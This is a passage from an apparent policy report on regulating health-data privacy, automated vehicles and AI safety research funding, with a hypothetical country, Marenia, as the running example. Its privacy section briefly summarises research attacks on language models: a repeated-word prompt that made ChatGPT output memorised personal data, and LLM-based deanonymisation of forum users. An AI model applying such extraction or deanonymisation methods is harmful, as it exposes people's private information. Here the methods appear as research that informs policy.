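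Governments would also have to decide which conversations a rule should cover. If it covers only products sold as health services, it misses people who describe their symptoms in ordinary ChatGPT, where OpenAI may use conversations for training unless the user opts out. If it covers all health information, the developer has to scan every conversation to find it. Making "no training" the default for all conversations would avoid both problems, but developers would lose much more training data and would resist more strongly.

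The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, uses permits to control the reuse of health data. Most of its rules on reuse apply from March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, such as genetic data, from 2031. A developer that wants to train a medical model will apply to a public body for a permit, state its purpose and work on the records inside a secure computing environment. The regulation allows training and testing of algorithms for health research. It forbids using the records to advertise, to deny somebody insurance or to try to identify patients. The worst violations carry fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

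A company can take only anonymous results out of the secure environment. It is hard to say whether a trained model counts as anonymous, because models can memorise their training data. Another weakness, according to Christakis, is that a chatbot company could gather comparable records directly from consenting users without ever applying for a permit. University researchers would then face stricter oversight than the company with the largest collection.

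#### Demanding deletion

California's Delete Act lets residents send a single deletion request to every registered data broker through a state website that opened in January 2026. Since 1 August, brokers have had to collect the requests at least every 45 days and delete the data, or face a penalty of $200 per request for each day they are late. Another California law that took effect in January makes brokers report whether they sold data to a generative AI developer, or shared it with one, in the past year. A third restricts the collection and use of data about people at family planning clinics.

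The Delete Act defines a broker as a business that sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. OpenAI has a direct relationship with its users, so the patient would have to use California's general privacy law to ask OpenAI itself to delete her summary.

Deleting a file also doesn't remove what a model learned from it. In 2022 the FTC made the company formerly called Weight Watchers destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. An agency would find it much harder to order the destruction of a frontier model with millions of users over a few thousand misused records. Retraining without those records would cost the developer millions of dollars, so it is far cheaper to keep patient records out of training in the first place.

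### Why removing names is not enough

Developers and researchers often answer privacy concerns by removing names. HIPAA offers two ways to "de-identify" a record, after which the law no longer restricts its use. Under the "safe harbor" method, the holder deletes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and exact dates. Under "expert determination", a specialist must conclude that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Under S.3097, safe harbor alone would no longer be enough.

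Exact dates are on the list because they can identify people even without names. In a town of 20,000 people with ages spread evenly over 80 years, there would be about 58,000 possible combinations of sex and date of birth. Around seven in ten people would have a combination that nobody else in town shares, so an employer who knew an employee's date of birth could find her record in a file with the names removed. With only the year of birth, there are 160 combinations, and about 125 people share each one. Even then, a list of diagnoses or a doctor's description of an unusual accident can make a patient unique.

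AI has made this kind of matching easier in free text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues built a system in which language models extract clues from a person's writing, search for similar profiles and compare the best candidates. They tested it on accounts whose true matches they knew, including users of the forum Hacker News who also had LinkedIn profiles. At best, it found 68 per cent of the matches, with nine in ten of its answers correct. The best older method found almost none at that accuracy. The tests used online posts, so they do not measure the risk to hospital records. But doctors' notes also mention jobs, families and places, and patients discuss their illnesses online.

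#### Models that memorise

A model can also reveal its training data to someone who never sees the original file. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it sometimes stopped and produced other text, which they compared with a large collection of internet text. They spent about $200 and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages that matched word for word. Nearly 17 per cent of the outputs they examined contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

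That experiment used a model that is now old, and much of the text had been on public websites. Researchers at Yale studied medical data more directly in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025). They examined models adapted with medical texts and tests, and also trained some on more than 13,000 real inpatient records. Memorisation appeared in every setting and was more common than earlier studies had found for general text. Some of it is useful, since a medical model should remember treatment guidelines, but it is dangerous when a model remembers details about an individual patient.

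A model is less likely to memorize a single record among trillions of words than one in a small dataset it is trained on repeatedly. Regulators should therefore worry more about a hospital supplier fine-tuning a model on local records than about one stray document in a frontier model's training data. The supplier is also much easier for them to regulate.

#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about one person. Imagine running the same analysis twice, once with a patient's record and once without it. The method adds random noise so that every possible result is almost equally likely in both cases. For any set of results *S*:

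Pr(result in *S* with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in *S* without the record)

The same limit holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, no result can be more than e (about 2.72) times as likely in one case as in the other.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his neighbour's record is in a clinic's file of HIV patients. His odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. If the clinic publishes statistics with ε = 1, they can raise his odds to at most 0.111 × 2.72 = 0.302. That is a probability of 0.302 ÷ 1.302, or about 23 per cent.

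| ε | Highest level a 10 per cent suspicion can reach |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 per cent |
| 1 | 23 per cent |
| 2 | 45 per cent |
| 5 | 94 per cent |

Values of ε add up. If the clinic publishes two separate analyses with ε = 1 each, the combined limit is the one for ε = 2. A law that only requires "differential privacy" therefore requires almost nothing. It has to set a maximum total ε and specify whether that total covers all of a patient's records or only one document about her.

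The noise makes results less accurate. For a simple count with ε = 1, the standard method gives an answer within about three of the truth 95 per cent of the time. That error hardly matters to a study of 4,000 diabetics, but it could ruin a study of four children with a rare disease. The loss is greater when training a model. In 2025 Google used the technique to train a small language model, VaultGemma, with an ε of 2 for each short stretch of text, plus a tiny allowance for failure. It found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. A frontier developer would not accept that loss voluntarily, though a hospital supplier building a narrow tool might.

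### The cost to research and patients

Strict rules can harm patients too. Researchers need large collections of records to find rare side effects, and the people who agree to take part often differ from those who don't. If S.3097 ended reliance on safe harbor, small hospitals that share data would have to pay an expert. The bill reduces the harm by not applying its restrictions on collecting and keeping data to research overseen by an ethics board. The European system includes patients' records unless the patients opt out. This keeps more people in the data than asking each of them first, but it gives less weight to individual choice.

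Patients also gain from moving their records freely. Kristen Valdes, whose daughter has a rare disease, has had to use more than 40 patient portals, according to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026). She blames poor sharing between systems for a dangerous gap in her daughter's care. Valdes also runs b.well, the company that connects ChatGPT Health to hospital records, so she has a commercial interest in the new HIPAA rule. But her problem is real, and it must be harder for people without her expertise.

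The health department also expects the rule to save money overall, costing about $784 million in the first year and saving about $798 million (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*). Those figures cover paperwork and staff time, so an official can learn little from them about what happens to a record after it reaches an app.

A government should therefore keep the patient's right to send a record anywhere and put the duties on whoever receives it. Making hospitals slower to release records would protect privacy mainly by causing patients to give up on their requests.

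### What a frontier developer would do differently

Health data rules can change how a developer stores conversations, whom it shares them with and where it launches a product. All five companies left Europe out when they released their health assistants. Christakis attributes this to the strict European rules that apply once a product connects to medical records. He argues that the companies could have left out that connection and still offered Europeans the separate storage and the promise not to train. By offering these features only as a package, they withheld the safeguards from people who were already asking chatbots about their health.

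The companies made their promises about training before any federal health privacy law required them. A law that repeated those promises might change little at first, but it would matter later if a developer under pressure to earn more from advertising wanted to weaken its promises, or if an inspector asked for proof.

None of these rules makes a developer test a model for dangerous capabilities or delay its release. They hardly affect models that already exist, and a frontier developer can do without hospital records because it has so much other text. A health ministry that wants to know how often a model invents drug doses still has to request that information separately.

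Marenia has one advantage that American regulators lack. Its single health service controls the connection through which apps would fetch records, and no law obliges it to connect every app a patient chooses. It could admit only companies that sign a contract promising not to sell the records or train on them, to delete them within 30 days of a request, and to report leaks within 72 hours. The service could cut off a company that broke the contract.

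A developer might decide that 15 million people are not worth the trouble, as it could already do in Europe. But it would give up only one feature, and the ministry could offer the same terms to its competitors. Patients could also bypass the contract by photographing a discharge summary and uploading it themselves, so Marenia would still need a general privacy law that covers chatbots.

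## Writing rules for automated vehicles

A dangerous car, unlike a leaked health record, can be stopped. Marenia's vehicle agency could order it off the road within hours, but the country's traffic law is still written as if every car had a human driver.

### Levels of automation and the missing driver

SAE International, an engineering association, divides driving automation into six levels. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, explains where today's cars fall on this scale.

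| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly | Drive | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and be ready to take over at any time | Ford's BlueCruise |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Take over when the car asks | Very few cars |
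| 4 | Drives in certain conditions without human supervision | Nothing | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing | None exists |

Up to Level 2, the law needs little change. The person at the wheel is supposed to be watching the road, so the police fine them if the car runs a red light. At Level 3, the person may look away until the car signals them to take over, and the law has to specify how soon after that they become responsible again. A Level 4 taxi may have nobody in it, so a government has to decide who pays the fine, who is responsible for a death and whom the fire brigade should call when the car blocks a street.

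California now lets police cite the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). Assembly Bill 1777, which gives police this power, also lets officials tell the cars to stay out of an emergency area. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by making a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answerable for how the car drives. Under the Act, a person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control, but must take over when the car issues a proper request.

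### Three ways to admit a vehicle to the road

| | United States | EU and UN type approval | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the vehicle | The manufacturer certifies it | A national authority approves each type before sale | The transport secretary authorises it for self-driving, on top of ordinary type approval |
| Who lets it drive without a human | The states; California requires permits | Each country, through its traffic law | The same authorisation, plus a licensed operator if nobody in the car is in charge |
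| Status in late 2026 | In force, with federal standards under revision | In force for some systems; a broader UN regulation is pending | Act passed; the government plans full operation in the second half of 2027 |

#### Self-certification and state permits

American manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not how well a computer drives. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet the standards without passing a driving test.

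A car without pedals needs an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Amazon's Zoox obtained a two-year exemption in the summer of 2026. Tesla deployed its Cybercab in Austin without going through that process, and NHTSA opened an investigation, according to Techdirt. Self-certification saves a government work before a launch, but the government then needs investigators who can challenge a company that has already put its cars on the road.

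In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. It also plans to define "behavioral competencies" for these vehicles and tests to measure them, according to *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether their vehicles pass. That is fair to manufacturers, but a fixed list of tests can miss situations that computers handle badly. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) mentions cars that drove into flood water and through an active crime scene.

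Congress has several proposals before it. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year and require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would set national standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency crews. It was introduced in July (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

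California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. New DMV rules let companies apply to run driverless heavy trucks, and the Teamsters union is suing to block the rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

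California will also penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (2026). The penalty can reach $10,000, and companies must provide stronger operator support from 2028 (IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026)). The support may matter more than the penalty, because 30 minutes is a long delay at a fire.

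#### Type approval

Under type approval, an authority examines a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also require an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and they limit each type to 1,500 vehicles a year. Each country still decides under its own traffic law whether approved vehicles may drive themselves on its roads.

Many countries outside the EU apply the United Nations' vehicle regulations and accept each other's approvals. One of these regulations has covered Level 3 lane-keeping systems since 2021. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it for a vote in June. Governments have six months to object to a new regulation, so this one could not take effect before 2027.

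#### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Act requires a principle that automated vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because police records show how often all drivers crash, but nobody knows how many miles the careful ones drive.

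The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do.

Marenia has too few engineers to copy the whole British system. It could accept vehicles with UN approval and focus its own staff on a local driving permit. The foreign authority that granted the approval would have examined the car's braking and safety systems, and Marenian staff would check whether the car recognized local road signs and stopped for local police.

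### From test permit to recall

Suppose a company wants to run fifty driverless taxis in Marenia's capital. The agency first lets it test with trained drivers at the wheel, and later without them. Testing puts other road users at risk, and they never agreed to take part. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a critic who compares such tests to drug trials, where a company testing a cancer drug can't excuse a death by saying that cancer would have killed people anyway. The permit should therefore require insurance, crash reports and an agreed way to stop the tests.

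Before carrying the public, the company submits a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Its main claim might be that the taxis are acceptably safe in the capital, in daylight, on roads with a limit of 50 kilometres an hour. The company divides this into smaller claims, for example that the car notices a child stepping out from behind a bus, and that it stops safely if a sensor fails. It supports each with evidence from simulations, track tests and driving abroad.

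A safety case can cover rare dangers that have not yet appeared in crash records. But the company writes it, and may overlook a danger or choose flattering evidence. The agency needs the right to see the underlying data, hire an independent reviewer and reject a weak case. If the agency lacks the staff to review a safety case properly, requiring one will achieve little.

The agency then permits a small deployment, perhaps fifty cars in daylight in one district, and widens it as evidence accumulates. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. Software updates complicate this stage because they can change overnight how the whole fleet drives. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer"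 on their safety data after a major update. The permit could at least require the company to report such an update and submit a revised safety case.

#### The Standing General Order on crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a Level 2 system, was active within 30 seconds of the impact. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 made the order less demanding:

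| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Report within one day, with an update after ten | Report within five days |
| Minor crashes of automated vehicles | Monthly report for any property damage | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000 |
| Level 2 crashes in which the only trigger is a towed vehicle | Report | No report |

Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. The higher damage threshold was sensible, because a car that scraped its underside on a car-park ramp used to count as a crash. IIHS found that, of the 736 relevant crashes from 2021 to 2024, a person would probably have reported only 22 per cent to the police. The longer deadline is harder to defend, since a faulty fleet can drive millions of miles in a week.

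The order passes the four-part reporting test because it has a named recipient, a trigger, a deadline and penalties. Its biggest gap is that companies don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drive. Ten crashes could be a very good record over 100 million miles but a very bad one over 100,000. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and its competitors do not, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

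*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an analysis of 2,450 incidents, found other problems with the form. Waymo enters "None" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered "Remote", so a search for "None" returns almost only Waymo crashes. Companies also write their own crash descriptions. When an AI model used these descriptions to judge whether the police would normally hear of a crash, it wrongly answered no for 18 per cent of the crashes in which an airbag had opened, because the descriptions never mentioned the airbag. A regulator should define every field, require companies to report mileage and ask for video.

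#### A recall that did not end the problem

The last step is to stop a vehicle that proves dangerous. In May 2026, Waymo cars drove into construction zones on California freeways. The company paused freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis. In a software recall, the company sends corrected code to its fleet, usually without bringing in any cars. Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year.

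On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a freeway, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the repeated incursions, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

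According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order restricted both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, so Waymo could not relabel its trips as tests. It may still test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. To regain driverless access, it has to show that its cars reliably recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles.

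Waymo replied that the Burlingame incident caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). That is true, but a regulator should act before a car hits a road worker. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides outside California, where it had offered them in three areas, in addition to two within the state (Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A state order therefore changed the service in places where the state had no authority.

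The June recall showed that Waymo had changed its software, but not that the change worked. Marenia's agency could require a company to recreate the situation its vehicles failed to handle, using a test track, before it restores full service.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Deaths are the harm that matters most, but they are rare for each mile driven. Suppose human drivers have a death rate of *r* per mile. If an automated fleet has the same rate, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet is no worse, a regulator needs enough death-free miles to reduce that chance to 5 per cent:

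*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r*

At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109) to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made this calculation famous in 2016. The required distance depends on the human rate, which has ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.4, the distance falls to 214 million miles.

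Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed at a human rate of 1.09 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing this test by completing 275 million miles without a death, so failing it doesn't show that a fleet is dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, although the software and the roads change.

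Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. In the first 127 million miles, they were in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that this was a worse rate than the average for American drivers, who travel about 80 million miles per death.

Two deaths are too few to support that comparison. At the average human rate, a fleet covering 127 million miles would have two or more deaths nearly half the time. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo. Raifman's calculation divides a death in a collision between a Waymo and a human driver by Waymo's miles alone, whereas the national rate includes the miles of both cars when two human drivers collide.

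Regulators and researchers therefore count events that happen more often, such as injuries and airbag deployments. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so by the same formula a fleet would need to drive 14 million miles without one to show that its rate is no higher. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but a rare fault at high speed could kill people without changing the injury figures much. Regulators also use evidence from safety cases, driving tests and incidents that hurt nobody, such as the cars in the construction zone.

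### The evidence on Waymo

The newest figures come from Waymo itself. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 82 per cent fewer that set off an airbag.

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must send NHTSA and counts them regardless of fault. It takes human drivers' crashes from police records in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that go unreported, but does not adjust the figures for crashes in which airbags deploy or people are seriously injured. Other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation.

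IIHS made an independent comparison, though it also relied on Waymo's mileage data. Its researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same places and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction was much smaller in San Francisco, at 35 per cent, and there was too little data from Austin for a firm result. *Rise of the machines*, the study's abstract, reports that Waymo's cars were 91 per cent less likely to hit another vehicle from behind. It also warns that reading every report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

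Critics question whether Waymo's driving is comparable to human driving. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less, and that he had seen no unbiased analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the company's record but concedes that outside analysis would be more credible. The IIHS study has since partly addressed that objection.

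Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injury rates, because they have no occupants to injure. Jang found that 52 per cent of the driverless vehicles in reported crashes were empty. Among severe crashes, 28 per cent of those involving automated vehicles injured someone, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. Counting only occupied automated vehicles raised their figure to 44 per cent, which removed about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. Because airbag deployments fell by a similar amount, empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the benefit.

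Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants to know how much Waymo's remote staff contribute. Waymo says that they give the car information when it is unsure, and an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that the programme followed industry standards. Regulators cannot learn from either statement how often the cars need help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked intersections. A city planning for an earthquake should ask what happens when hundreds of cars need help at once.

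The evidence is now strong that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the surface streets where they operate. But the comparison leaves out freeways, so the 95 per cent figure does not contradict California's order. Tesla and Zoox also cannot rely on Waymo's record when they apply for permits.

Safer trips might also not make a city safer if people travel much more. With 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. That is unlikely if they replace cars, but replacing train journeys with robotaxi trips can add risk even if people travel no further.

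### Cruise and the power to suspend

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco in 2023. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver fled.

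Cruise employees met state and federal officials the next day. More than a hundred people at the company already knew about the dragging, but those at the meetings did not mention it and tried to let officials see it in a video instead. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise said that it played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired found that internet trouble had probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The firm blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, but found no proof that employees had set out to deceive officials. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

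The DMV learned about it from another agency and obtained the full video ten days after the meeting. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, because it considered the cars unsafe and believed the company had misrepresented the facts. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars and its chief executive resigned. The next month it dismissed nine senior managers and cut about a quarter of its staff.

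The penalties came more slowly:

- $112,500 to California's utilities commission
- $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports
- $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of submitting a false report

The penalties total about $2.1 million, much less than the roughly $10 million Cruise paid the victim. They are unlikely to have changed General Motors' plans, since the company had spent more than $10 billion on the business. The suspension did change those plans, because it took away the market that the spending was meant to win. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition, so the suspension was probably one cause among several.

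California succeeded because it controlled something Cruise needed and could act without first winning a court case. But it relied on Cruise's account of the crash until another agency corrected that account, and a less visible failure might have stayed hidden. A regulator can reduce that risk by requiring companies to hand over all recordings within a day and by sharing reports with other agencies. It can also punish concealment more severely than the crash itself, so that companies have more reason to report honestly.

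### What could carry over to frontier models

Staged permission could work for an AI model at the application layer. Marenia's health service could let a new model draft letters in one hospital, with a doctor checking each one, and add hospitals as it learned the error rate. Frontier developers already release some models to trusted partners first. A host government could require such a stage, while a middle power could require it only for use on its own territory.

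Incident reporting for automated vehicles is also a good model for advanced AI, including the lesson that crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage. If a developer reports that its model invented forty drug doses, a ministry needs to know whether the model wrote a thousand letters or ten million. The ministry should ask for the number of uses and the model version with each report, and define an incident precisely enough that two companies would count the same way.

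The power to suspend a system is most useful when a regulator can apply it to some uses and not others. California closed freeways to Waymo but left surface streets open, whereas the US export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone. A health ministry could suspend a model for prescriptions but keep using it for appointment letters. It would first need to write that power into the contract or the law and have a backup system ready.

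Other parts of vehicle regulation depend on the car being a physical object on a public road. The state controls the road, police can see a car in the wrong place, and a crash leaves damage that others can photograph. An AI's wrong answer in a private chat may have no outside witness. A car company can also correct every vehicle in its fleet, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot correct copies that others have downloaded.

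Automated cars can also be compared with human drivers, using decades of police records. Nobody has equivalent records for everything a general-purpose model does, and competence at one task says little about safety at another. Regulators also couldn't estimate the risk of the worst harms by counting them, because they would be too rare and too large. If a government would tolerate a certain kind of catastrophe at most once in a thousand years, the formula for car deaths would require about 3,000 years without one. Regulators of frontier models therefore have to rely more heavily on safety cases and pre-release tests than car regulators do, although the science behind those tests is much less mature than that of crash testing.

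## Funding foundational research

A government that cannot license AI developers can still fund the research needed to test their models. Frontier developers have little reason to publish tests that their own models would fail. Car makers had the same incentive, so governments and insurers spent decades developing crash tests. Funding this research requires no new legal power, and a country without a frontier developer may still have excellent universities that could do the work.

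### What companies leave undone

Frontier companies employ many safety researchers. But regulators, customers and competitors can all use the results of safety research, so a company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit and will tend to do less than the public would want. This affects five kinds of work:

- Measurement methods, which show how often a model fails and which dangerous tasks it can do.
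- Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model. Companies study their own models this way, but they choose what to publish.
- Safety techniques, such as training a model to accept correction. A company has most reason to fund the ones that improve its current product.
- Verification tools, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification.
- Independent experts, whom a company cannot supply, because people on its payroll are not independent of it.

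Research into better testing methods is worth most for rare failures, which are expensive to test for with current methods. Suppose Marenia's health ministry wants to be 95 per cent confident that an AI assistant invents a drug dose in fewer than one discharge letter in 1,000. By the formula for car deaths, doctors would have to check about 3,000 letters and find no invented dose. At three minutes a letter and $100 an hour, the test would cost $15,000. If the failure had to stay below one in a million letters, the same test would cost $15 million, and the ministry would have to repeat it after every major update.

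### Choosing a topic

An official choosing a research topic to fund should first ask whether somebody else would do the work anyway. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose Challenge Fund gives researchers between £50,000 and £200,000, asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" and for a clear path to practical use.

Funding plans can change quickly. In 2024 ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, began a programme to develop mathematical guarantees for powerful AI, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation that would train specialised AI to use the programme's proof tools, and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids. It then cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed.

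In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought companies would soon supply most of the abilities he had planned to pay for, and that he would probably have rejected every bid. His successor, Ammann, says in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million went to the proof tools instead. The teams lost months of work, but ARIA avoided a much larger waste.

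Funders also have to decide which dangers to study. Canada's research programme chose to start with current and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that AI might threaten human survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). Its early projects included work on disinformation and companion chatbots. Britain's Alignment Project funds work on alignment, or getting AI to do what people intend and to stay under human control.

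A country can also join another's programme to cover a subject it has neglected. Canada put C$1 million into the Alignment Project, which supports four Canadian teams with up to C$165,000 a year each (Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

### Choosing a funder

Research councils and defence agencies pick projects differently. The US National Science Foundation relies on outside scientists to review proposals. In 2023 it opened a $20 million programme on safe AI systems with the foundation Open Philanthropy, and the first awards totalled $10.9 million. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hires programme managers for a few years to set a technical target, fund competing teams and drop those that fall behind.

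DARPA's method works best when everyone can see whether a team has succeeded. A decade ago its HACMS programme used mathematical proofs to secure the software of an unmanned helicopter. Attackers who started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer could not reach the flight controls. Alignment has no equally clear target, since researchers disagree about what would count as a solution. A funder that makes many small grants is less likely to spend all its money pursuing the wrong target.

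The EU plans to buy much of its evaluation capacity from contractors. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of work over three years to develop tests for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The sum is small, but the results will go to the AI Office, which can act on them.

Funders can also pool their money. The Alignment Project combines contributions from charities, companies including Anthropic and Microsoft, and the British, Canadian and Australian governments. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Company money pays for more research, but it creates a conflict of interest if a project might embarrass the company. A government that accepts such money should keep donors out of the choice of projects and give researchers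 a written right to publish.

### Grants, prizes, staff and computing power

Grants suit work whose outcome nobody can specify in advance. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grantees could receive between £50,000 and £1 million, plus computing power and advice from AISI's researchers. One grantee, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system that checks its own hypotheses in language people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Most projects are too new to have produced much.

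The project also shows how hard it is for researchers to plan around public money. AISI announced that applications for a second round would open in summer 2026, and a scientist might have turned down another job to prepare for it. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

A funder that offers a prize pays only for success, so it need not predict who will succeed. DARPA gave $4 million in 2025 to the winner of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. But entrants have to cover their own costs until they win, which favours companies and rich universities. A prize also needs a test that nobody can cheat, and many AI safety problems have no such test.

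In-house staff cost more to keep than grants, which can end. But staff can negotiate with developers, handle secret information and answer a regulator's question the same day. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. Its budget was £66 million in the 2025 financial year. Britain's science department (DSIT, 2025) planned to spend £60 million a year from then until 2030 just to maintain AISI's current operations. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

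The last option is to provide computing power or access to models. *Our Priorities*, by the American advocacy group ARI, calls for generous funding of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power they could not afford. Developers may instead offer credits for using their models. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits cost the companies less than their stated value, and researchers who build their methods around one company's model may find it hard to switch to another.

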